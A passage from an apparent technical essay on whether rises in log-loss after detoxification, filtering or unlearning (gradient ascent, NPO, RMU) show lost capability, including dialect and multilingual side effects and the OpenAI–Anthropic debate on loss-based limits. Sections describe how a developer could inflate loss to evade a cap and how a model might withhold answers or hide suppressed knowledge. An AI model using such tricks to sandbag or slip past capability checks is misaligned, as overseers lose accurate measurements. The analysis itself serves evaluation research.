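Test text that also appeared in the training data can make a harmless intervention look harmful. Suppose the running example's model would have a log-loss of 2.00 on new text, but 2% of the test tokens come from passages it has memorised. If its loss on those tokens is 0.10, its measured log-loss is $0.98 \times 2.00 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 1.962$. An intervention that makes the model forget the exact wording of those passages, and changes nothing else, brings the loss to 2.00, a rise of 0.038. That is larger than the rise from Intervention B, yet the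 model predicts new text as well as before. Testing on text written after the developer collected the training data avoids the problem. Sometimes the developer wants the model to forget exact passages, for privacy or copyright reasons, and then this rise is the intended effect.

A handful of tokens can also dominate the mean. If the loss on one token in 1,000 rises by 15 nats, the average rises by 0.015. A rise of 15 nats divides the token's probability by 3.3 million, for example from 0.135 to 0.00000004. A model that is slightly worse at every token can have the same average:

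| | One token in 1,000 rises by 15 nats | Every token rises by 0.015 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rise | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Median rise | 0 | 0.015 |
| Largest rise | 15 | 0.015 |
| Mean rise, leaving out the 0.1% of tokens that rose most | 0 | 0.015 |

The left column might come from a model that has stopped using one banned word, and the right from a model that is a little less capable overall. The median distinguishes the two, but it ignores any change that affects fewer than half of the tokens, so Intervention A would also have a median rise of zero. A researcher therefore has to look at the tokens with the largest rises. The rise is weak evidence about the model's knowledge if those tokens are one symbol repeated hundreds of times, but it may be strong evidence if they are the names of reagents.

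GeDi, a detoxification method, combines a model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found "nearly infinite perplexities" at GeDi's default strength of 30, presumably because it gave almost no probability to some tokens that people had written. The researchers used a strength of 0.3 instead.

### Detoxification and dialect

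That paper was one of two in 2021 that broke down the side effects of detoxification by dialect and by the people a text mentions. It applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on nontoxic comments, and output filtering, which generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

The researchers measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets in white-aligned English, on their equivalents in African-American English, and on 1,000 nontoxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The factors of 2.1 and 4.3 for PPLM come from this test. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, a gap of 1.1 nats per token. At GeDi's strongest setting the gap was 6.0 nats, so detoxification accounts for about 4.9 of them. The tweets came in matched pairs, so a difference in subject matter can't explain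 the gap.

Human judgements showed the same pattern. Crowdworkers compared the four methods' continuations of 100 tweet openings, half in each dialect, with those of the original GPT-2. They judged all four methods less toxic, but text quality was consistently lower for openings in African-American English. They preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often in that dialect as in white-aligned English. They also rated output filtering as less fluent than GPT-2. Log-loss could not reflect this difference, because the filter acts after the model has produced its probabilities and so leaves perplexity unchanged.

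The paper traces the disparity to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those minorities become associated with the toxic label. All four methods learn from such labels, and applying the methods more strongly makes the bias worse.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering training data. They calculated the rise in loss relative to an unfiltered model on the same documents, so that text that was already hard to predict would not distort the comparison. Their test text included Wikipedia sentences about actors and about ethnic groups, and tweets in both dialects. The unfiltered model had nearly equal losses on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412 nats), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Text about Hispanic Americans started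 with a lower loss than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68 nats), but its loss rose more than that of any other ethnic group.

Before filtering, the loss was 5.53 on African-American English tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, and filtering widened that gap too. The toxicity classifier used to filter the training documents scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets, so filtering by its scores removes text in that dialect along with abuse.

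Later studies have found the same bias at other stages of building a model. *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on African-American English from social media, song lyrics and dialogue. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, the systems that score responses during preference training. Summarising this work, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African-American English from training corpora, and that reward models are on average about 4% less accurate on the dialect. Either problem would tend to make a model worse at predicting the dialect, though neither finding measures the resulting rise in log-loss.

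*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), however, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had lost its safeguards, on questions in African-American English. The version without safeguards was about as accurate (1% lower), but its explanations used even simpler language than the original's, which increased the difference in how the model answered the two dialects. The safeguards therefore seem to have kept that difference smaller.

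### Unlearning across languages

The cost of an intervention can also fall on speakers of a language in which nobody tested it. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, studied unlearning in Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. They taught it facts about 200 invented authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of the authors in one language at a time. After each run they measured perplexity in all ten languages, on 500 ordinary web sentences per language. Five of the ten runs show the range:

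| Language of unlearning | Mean rise in perplexity over ten languages | Language with the largest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | Indonesian | 0.71 |
| Russian | 0.73 | Russian | 1.12 |
| Korean | 0.88 | Japanese | 1.09 |
| Hindi | 1.25 | Farsi | 1.56 |
| Farsi | 1.44 | Farsi | 2.57 |

On average, unlearning in Farsi did more than two and a half times as much damage as unlearning in English, and the damage was greatest in Farsi. In four of the ten runs, the largest rise was in a language other than the one used for unlearning. A developer who unlearned in English and tested only in English would have missed the larger rise in Indonesian. When the unlearning targeted national stereotypes instead of facts, perplexity on Japanese text rose significantly regardless of the language used.

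Farashah and colleagues' own figures give little support to their suggestion that unlearning is more disruptive in languages with less training data, and they note that Indonesian is an exception. They sort the ten languages into three classes by the amount of data available, and the mean rise is 0.98 in the richest class, 1.02 in the middle class and 0.98 in the poorest. Farsi is in the middle class, and so is Russian, which had the second-smallest rise.

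Some of the smaller differences may also be noise, because the study used 500 sentences per language. The study reports differences in perplexity, and the same difference is a larger rise in log-loss when the starting perplexity is lower. A rise of 2.57 is 0.23 nats if perplexity started at 10 and 0.06 nats if it started at 40. Ratios of perplexity, or differences in log-loss, would make the languages easier to compare. Even bits per byte would need care, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and two for a Farsi one.

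### What a report should break down

An average rise is a weighted sum, so a report can show how much each kind of text contributes to it. Here is an invented breakdown of a rise of 0.030 nats:

| Text | Share of tokens | Rise in log-loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 88% | 0.005 | 0.0044 |
| Code | 10% | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Farsi | 1% | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 1% | 2.00 | 0.0200 |

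Two thirds of this rise comes from the text the developer was targeting, and the loss on English prose has hardly changed. But perplexity on Farsi has gone up by 65%, which you can't see from the average alone.

The rise is easiest to break down by domain, because suitable test sets exist. They include Magnusson and colleagues' benchmark and the set of 18,523 documents used in *Byte Language Models*, which has separate sources for books, Reddit, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of the benchmark's 546 domains would appear to have changed by chance even if none had, so each figure needs an estimate of its error.

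Comparing languages or social groups takes more work. Matched texts, such as translations or the paired tweets used in 2021, keep the content constant while the language or dialect varies. A report should also separate text that mentions a group from text by its members. The 2021 studies found disproportionate rises on both, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

The position of a rise within a document can help identify its cause. If a chat model's loss is higher only because its template is missing, the rise should be largest in the opening tokens and shrink as the context makes clear what sort of text it is. If the model avoids starting dangerous protocols but can still predict the rest, the loss should be high only where the dangerous text begins. If it can no longer predict the chemistry, the loss should stay high on the technical terms to the end of the document.

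## Does log-loss measure capability?

If a rise in log-loss isn't due to chance or a faulty comparison, it suggests that the model has become less capable. There is good evidence that models with lower log-loss tend to be more capable, but nearly all of it comes from comparing models trained in the ordinary way, to predict text.

### Models with equal loss

For many tasks, developers can't use the size of a training run to predict how well the model will perform. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, while performance on some tasks gets worse, or gets worse and then recovers.

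The pattern is more regular when researchers plot test scores against pretraining loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed studying abilities in terms of pretraining loss instead of model size or training compute. They reported that models with the same loss performed alike, even if one was larger and another had trained on more text.

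*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) extended the result. As Lourie and colleagues summarise it, models trained on the same data that have the same pretraining loss also have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and assume it holds in their own experiments, which use models with 4 million to 268 million parameters.

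The condition about data is essential because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, the training data determine how loss on one kind of text relates to loss on another. A model trained on a lot of code and one trained on a lot of medical papers could have the same loss on ordinary web pages but very different programming abilities.

Nobody has fully explained why log-loss corresponds to capability, but one plausible explanation is that models learn things in roughly the same order during ordinary training. A model lowers its average loss on a large corpus by learning a vast number of regularities, from spelling to the rules of algebra. If models learn the common and easy ones before the rare and difficult ones, then two models with the same loss would have learned roughly the same regularities.

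In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples from one corpus, Dolma-3. Some models read each document once and some read it many times. Others also trained on paraphrases, in which a small language model had rewritten the documents as questions, tables and other formats. The researchers then compared each model's loss on held-out documents with its average accuracy on five benchmarks, mostly of reading comprehension and common sense. All the models fell on a single curve relating loss to accuracy, so a model that had reread a small sample was about as accurate as one that had reached the same loss by reading a larger sample once.

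This result is a little more general than the fixed-data condition requires, because paraphrasing a document changes its style. But the models were small, and their accuracy was close to random guessing on harder benchmarks, such as the mathematics problems in GSM8K and the programming problems in HumanEval. For those benchmarks, Qin and colleagues measured each model's log-loss on the text of the correct answer. A link between two log-losses is less surprising than a link between log-loss and whether a model can solve the problem.

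### When the lowest loss did not give the best model

Two studies from 2026 found exceptions. One of them concerns weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further, on twelve tasks. The tasks included mathematics, medical questions and a safety task. Here is what happened to three models with a billion parameters that differed only in weight decay:

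| Weight decay in pretraining | Log-loss after pretraining | Rank on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 2 |

The top two rows differ by 0.012 nats, about as much as some small models differ between random seeds. The top and bottom rows differ by 0.098 nats, more than three times the rise from Intervention A or B. A developer who kept the model with the lowest loss would have kept the worst of the three for this purpose.

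The correspondence between loss and capability is supposed to hold across training settings, and weight decay is one of them. The two findings are compatible if loss tracks what a base model can already do but doesn't measure how readily it learns from later training, which Han and colleagues call plasticity. They found that stronger weight decay gave models a more orderly internal structure, in that a simple classifier could more accurately identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal activity. They suggest that this leaves less for fine-tuning to do. Developers fine-tune nearly every model before release, so plasticity affects the finished product even though the base model's loss doesn't measure it.

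Lower loss usually went with better results in this study too, and the exception may not extend to the largest models. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the largest tested, the same weight decay gave both the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned model. Han and colleagues say that for very large models trained for a long time, the benefits of a markedly lower loss may outweigh those of plasticity.

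The other study concerns low-rank pretraining, which saves memory by building a model's large grids of parameters, or the updates to them, from smaller grids. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared five such methods with ordinary training at three model sizes. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size. At 350 million parameters, its perplexity was 17.40 and CoLA's was 19.58, a gap of 0.118 nats in log-loss. Yet CoLA led in several task categories at the two larger sizes.

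This evidence is weaker than the weight decay result, because Shivagunde and colleagues trained each model only once and many of the benchmark scores were barely better than guessing. Among the smallest models, the one trained with a method called ReLoRA had by far the worst perplexity but the best score on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge. That score was 31.8%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, and guessing gets 25%. On BLiMP, a large grammar test with a standard error of only about 0.15 points, five of the six smallest models ranked in the same order as on perplexity, and only the CoLA model was out of place.

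Shivagunde and colleagues also used loss to predict average benchmark scores across 90 saved copies of their models. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the actual scores, which rose to about 0.91 when the researchers added eight measurements of the models' internal structure. But the models varied widely in loss. Perplexity in the finished models alone ranged from 17 to 43, a spread of 0.90 nats. Loss can separate good models from bad ones over that range and still fail to rank two models that differ by 0.03 nats, which is about how much a safety intervention often raises loss.

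### OpenAI's curve and Anthropic's reply

How loss relates to capability became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's losses. On held-out OpenAI code, GPT-3.5 had a log-loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and recent models were below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

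Pachocki regards most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining, so loss seemed to him the natural thing to track. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone.

One argument for limiting loss rather than training compute is that a developer who finds a more efficient way to train can reach a lower loss on the same compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who made this point and judged loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone. In METR's own analysis, Cotra, Denain and a colleague date the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's losses to February 2026, and that acceleration is a warning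 if loss measures capability.

But the same curve is evidence against treating loss as a complete measure of capability. Mowshowitz points out that it places GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pachocki himself notes that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

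The figures also have measurement problems. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His objection would hold even if the measurements were perfect, because a scale can rank models correctly without letting anyone predict what a model at 0.70 will be able to do.

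Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

His main objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's models differ even more:

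| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

These examples refute the claim that a base model's loss measures the capability of the finished model. They don't contradict the correspondence itself, which only compares base models with one another. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have such similar losses that they may share a base model or have closely related ones. If so, their losses would be nearly equal regardless of post-training.

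Kaplan also objected that a developer can make loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by rearranging the training or changing the format of the test. Evading a limit this way would take almost no effort. Finally, he worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

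Alongside loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each company measures loss on its own code, so he thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' loss curves but not the values.

The objection about manipulation applies to safety interventions because, if a developer can raise a model's loss on purpose without making the model less capable, a safety intervention can do the same by accident.

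### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that capability can grow while loss stays put. Ivanov estimated how fast this happens, using 19 reasoning models with public weights from January 2025 to July 2026. Their sizes ran from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Ivanov measured the log-loss of each base model on text written after the models' training data ended, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of the form

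$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{log-loss of the base model} + c \times \text{release date}.$$

The fitted value of $c$ was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two models were a year apart and their base models had the same loss, the later one would therefore score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% of the open-weight trend (interval 35% to 75%).

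Based on these figures, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models, especially under a cap. A cap would block pretraining, so developers would put more effort into post-training, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss.

The study also contains evidence that log-loss measures capability. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, although the models came from different developers and trained on different data. Some of that is due to release date, a proxy for everything that improved over time. The headline result changed little whether the test text was web pages, code or a miscellaneous mixture. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's figures come only from code and that newer models train on more code.

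Ivanov's estimate assumes that nobody is trying to make their loss look bad. His thought experiment about a model that never writes the letter Z shows how easy that would be. Banning Z outright makes perplexity infinite, which anyone would notice, but making Z much less likely is harder to spot. Suppose a developer takes the model with a log-loss of 2.00 and divides the probability of every token containing a Z by a million. Each such token in the test text then adds an extra 13.8 nats to the total loss. If one token in 300 contains a Z, the average loss rises by about 0.046, to 2.046.

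A model that never writes the letter Z would have some trouble with words like "zebra" and "zero", but it could still prove theorems and plan a cyberattack. The developer could remove this small handicap by training the model to write an unused symbol instead of Z and running a short program that turns the symbol back into a Z, so users would see no difference. Ivanov suspects that laboratories could find less contrived tricks of the same kind.

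### Loss restated as training compute

A rise of 0.01 nats sounds trivial, so researchers sometimes restate loss as a compute-equivalent, the amount of training compute at which an ordinary model would reach the same loss. The conversion relies on a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. Lourie and colleagues give the most widely used form. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens,

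$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{u}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{v}{D^{\beta}}.$$

No amount of training can bring the loss below $E$. The other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data.

Compute is proportional to $N \times D$, because the whole network runs on every token. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then shrinks by about $\alpha$ per cent of itself and the data term grows by about $\beta$ per cent of itself. The best split is where these changes cancel, at $\alpha u/N^{\alpha} = \beta v/D^{\beta}$. At that split the two terms stay in a constant ratio as the budget grows, and a little algebra gives

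$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $C$ is compute. If an intervention raises the loss from $L$ to $L'$, the model's compute-equivalent, as a fraction of the compute it actually used, is

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - E}{L' - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Suppose the running example follows $L = 1.7 + kC^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute and $k$ is a constant. A rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.01 moves the model from 0.30 to 0.31 above the floor of 1.7. Under this formula, compute is proportional to the distance from the floor raised to the power $-20$, so the 0.5% rise in loss is equivalent to training on $(0.30/0.31)^{20}$, or about 52%, of the compute. Halving the distance to the floor would take about a million times the compute.

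Compute-equivalents are useful because they put loss in units that developers pay for. They are also fragile, because nobody knows the floor for real text and the exponent varies between studies. Qin and colleagues' fit to their small models has a floor of 1.35 and values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that imply a $\gamma$ of about 0.17. Here is how the same two rises convert under different assumptions:

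| Floor | $\gamma$ | Compute-equivalent after a rise from 2.00 to 2.01 | Compute-equivalent after a rise from 2.00 to 2.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.05 | 52% | 15% |
| 1.80 | 0.05 | 38% | 6% |
| 1.70 | 0.17 | 82% | 57% |
| 1.35 | 0.17 | 91% | 77% |

The floor of 1.80 is the entropy assumed earlier for the text. Depending on the assumptions, a rise of 0.03 in log-loss could be equivalent to losing a quarter of the training compute or nearly all of it, so reports that give a compute-equivalent should also give the scaling law used to calculate it.

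Even the right scaling law gives a misleading estimate for Intervention A, which raised the loss only on the hazardous 1% of the corpus. The average loss rose from 2.00 to 2.03, which the formula, on the original assumptions, converts to 15% of the original compute. But a model trained on 15% of the compute would be worse at everything, and this one predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before. The trick with the letter Z comes out even lower, at 6%. For Intervention B, which raised the loss evenly, 15% might be a fair description.

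Converting each kind of text separately gives an absurd result for A. The compute-equivalent on ordinary text is 100%, as it should be, but on hazardous text it is $(0.30/3.30)^{20}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$. If the original training run took $10^{26}$ operations, this fraction equals about 150,000 operations, far fewer than a large model needs to process a single token. Converting by subject makes more sense when developers have filtered a subject out of pretraining, because those models are at least trained only to predict text.

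Intervention A would also weaken a cap on loss. Suppose the cap forbids training below a loss of 2.00 on the whole corpus. A developer who applies A has a model at 2.03 and may keep training. If the loss on hazardous text stays at 5.00, the average returns to 2.00 when the loss on ordinary text reaches 1.97, which by the same formula takes about 8.4 times the original compute. A safety measure applied in good faith would therefore allow the developer to build a much stronger model. Regulators could prevent this by leaving the targeted subject out of the test text. OpenAI's test text is its own code, which probably contains very little about nerve agents, so removing that subject would barely change the company's figure. Removing material about cyberattacks might change it more.

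### A different cause of the same change

In the studies that support the correspondence, loss and capability moved together because training a model for longer, or giving it more parameters, improved both its text prediction and its question answering. Resting heart rate is a fair guide to fitness among runners, but a drug can lower it without improving fitness. Similarly, a safety intervention may change a model's loss without changing its capability by a matching amount.

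Safety interventions change the loss differently from ordinary training. Data filtering and upweighting still train the model to predict text, but they change the training data, so comparing the result with the original model violates the fixed-data condition. Refusal training and most unlearning methods add a goal that conflicts with predicting the training distribution. If ordinary training picks up regularities in a standard order, these methods can remove one from the middle of that order and leave later ones in place. The model's average loss can then match that of an earlier model with quite different abilities.

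Temperature is a counterexample, because changing it changes the log-loss but not the ranking of the candidate tokens. A model that always writes its most probable token will produce the same text at any temperature, so it will get the same score on any exam.

Log-loss can also understate damage. Suppose an intervention destroys a model's ability to do organic chemistry, which affects only one token in 10,000. If the loss on those tokens rises by 3 nats, the average loss rises by 0.0003 nats and the compute-equivalent is 98%. Most researchers would dismiss that rise as noise, even though the model would no longer be useful to a chemist.

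A developer can check whether the correspondence survives a particular intervention by using copies of the model saved during pretraining. All of these copies trained on the same corpus, so plotting their benchmark scores against their losses gives the ordinary relationship for that model. Suppose the finished model has a loss of 2.00 and answers 62% of a large set of questions correctly, and that an earlier copy with a loss of 2.03 answers 60%. An intervention then raises the finished model's loss to 2.03:

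| Score after the intervention | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 62% | The rise did not reduce the abilities that the questions test |
| 60% | The damage resembles a loss of training |
| 50% | The damage is worse than the rise in loss suggests, or the model is withholding answers |

The set of questions has to be large, because a score near 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, nearly as large as the difference between the top two rows. It also has to cover the subjects that the intervention might affect. The weight decay result is a reason to fine-tune all the copies in the same way before testing them, since a base model's score may not show how well it will learn. The same fine-tuning can also help explain the bottom row. If a little of it brings the score back to 62%, the intervention probably suppressed the ability without removing it.

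## Unlearning after training: knowledge removed, hidden or damaged

A model that fails questions about a subject after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold most of it in a form that its answers no longer reveal. The training may also have damaged the model so badly that it fails questions about everything. These outcomes can occur together, and each raises log-loss on the forget set. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppressing the knowledge is often enough when a developer only needs to control a deployed model's outputs. It isn't enough when the weights are public, because anyone can train them further.

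### The retraining standard

Yoon and colleagues' strict definition compares an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch on the retain set. Retraining takes too much compute to do on every request, but it gives a standard for judging methods that use less. The definition compares probability distributions over models, because runs with different seeds produce different models. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between them, which researchers can measure in the models' parameters or outputs.

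The retrained model is the right comparison even if it is less capable than the original. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another model's mathematical reasoning without permission and now has to remove the influence of that data. If the data made the model better at mathematics in general, proper unlearning removes that improvement too. A method that keeps the improvement may be useful, but it leaves the data's influence in place. A retrained model can also often answer questions about the forgotten documents because other documents contain the same facts, so an unlearned model that fails every such question has lost more than it should.

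In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that the retrained model used for comparison should depend on the purpose of the removal. If someone asks a company to delete their emails, the comparison is a model trained without those emails. They call this untraining. If a developer wants to remove a dangerous subject, the forget set is only a sample of it, and the comparison is a model trained without any text on the subject. They reserve "unlearning" for this task.

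Untraining and unlearning should raise log-loss by very different amounts. Suppose a developer trained the running example's model on 5,000 documents about nerve agents, and its loss on 50 of them is 2.00. A model trained without those 50 might have a loss of 2.01 on them, because it learned the subject from the other 4,950. A model trained without all 5,000 might have a loss of 2.60 on the same 50. A rise to 2.60 would therefore be far too large for untraining but about right for unlearning.

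In both cases the loss on the forget set has a target, and raising the loss beyond it does not mean the model has forgotten more. A model that was never trained on a subject can still predict grammar, common words and whatever can be inferred from the context. In Welbl and colleagues' filtering experiment, even the strict filter raised the loss on the most toxic documents by only 0.90 nats. Unlearning methods often raise the loss on the forget set by much more.

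### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, a program works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent moves them in the opposite direction, using only the forget set, $F$. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\ln q(y\mid x)\right],$$

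which is the usual loss with its sign reversed. The hope is that climbing back up undoes the original descent.

Gradient ascent never settles, because log-loss has a lowest value but no highest one. If the correct token has probability $q$, a small increase in its raw score raises $\ln q$ by $1-q$ times that increase. Ordinary training therefore pushes the score up in proportion to $1-q$, which shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent pushes the score down in proportion to the same quantity, which approaches 1 as $q$ falls. A token with a probability of one in a billion is therefore pushed down harder than one with a probability of one half. The loss rises on all text, because the model uses the same parameters for all of it and even a nerve-agent protocol consists largely of ordinary words.

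Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The model's general performance quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Its resemblance to a retrained model improved briefly, then collapsed too. They also prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point by a distance proportional to the number of steps.

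*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) had reported that gradient ascent did little or no general damage to larger models and sometimes improved them after a few iterations. The targets were particular token sequences, and removing them in turn worked better than removing them all at once. A few steps of gradient ascent can therefore be harmless, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop. A common variant, gradient difference, adds the ordinary log-loss on the retain set to preserve the model's other predictions, but it also led to collapse in their tests.

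### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to weaken the push on text that the model has already become unlikely to produce. NPO treats the text to forget as the rejected half of a preference pair, with no accepted response. If $b$ is the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{q(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

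where $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades. This loss can't go below zero, however small $q$ becomes. Writing $r$ for the ratio $q/b$ and differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ falls to 0.67 when the text is a thousand times less probable than at the start, and to 0.18 when it is ten billion times less probable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

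A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a full-strength step lowers the log-probability of an answer by 1 nat, and that $\beta = 0.1$:

| Steps | Fall in log-probability, gradient ascent | Fall in log-probability, NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 8 |
| 100 | 100 | about 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 53 |

Under NPO, the fall in log-probability grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result for the parameters of their simple classifier. A fall of 53 nats is still far larger than if the model had never learned the material. NPO slows the divergence, but nothing in its formula stops it when the loss reaches that of the retrained model.

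The slower divergence helped considerably in practice. On the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO with an added retain loss was the only method that largely preserved general performance and gave answers that a statistical test could not reliably distinguish from the retrained model's. Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. They advise against moving the model as far as possible from its original predictions on the forget set, because the models that moved furthest wrote gibberish.

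### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activity and never refers to its output probabilities. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out the usual form of the method. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one layer and draws a random direction $u$. Training then pulls the hidden states of forget text towards a single point, $cu$, and holds those of retain text near their original values:

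$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\lVert h(x) - cu\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $R$ is the retain set, $h$ is the hidden state in the model being trained, and $h_0$ is the hidden state in the frozen copy. The constant $c$ sets how far the hidden states for the forget text move, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the retain text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that adjusts $c$ to the size of the hidden state.

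Log-loss on forget text rises as a side effect, because the later layers receive a hidden state that contains little information about the passage. Unlike the gradient ascent objective, RMU's forget term has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when every hidden state equals $cu$.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. An early version steered hidden states away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice, instead of in a random direction. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this version cut accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it fell much more on two of the test's subjects, virology and computer security. Much of the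 fall in virology looks like damage, because a model trained without the hazardous papers would probably still know introductory virology.

### Suppression at a low price

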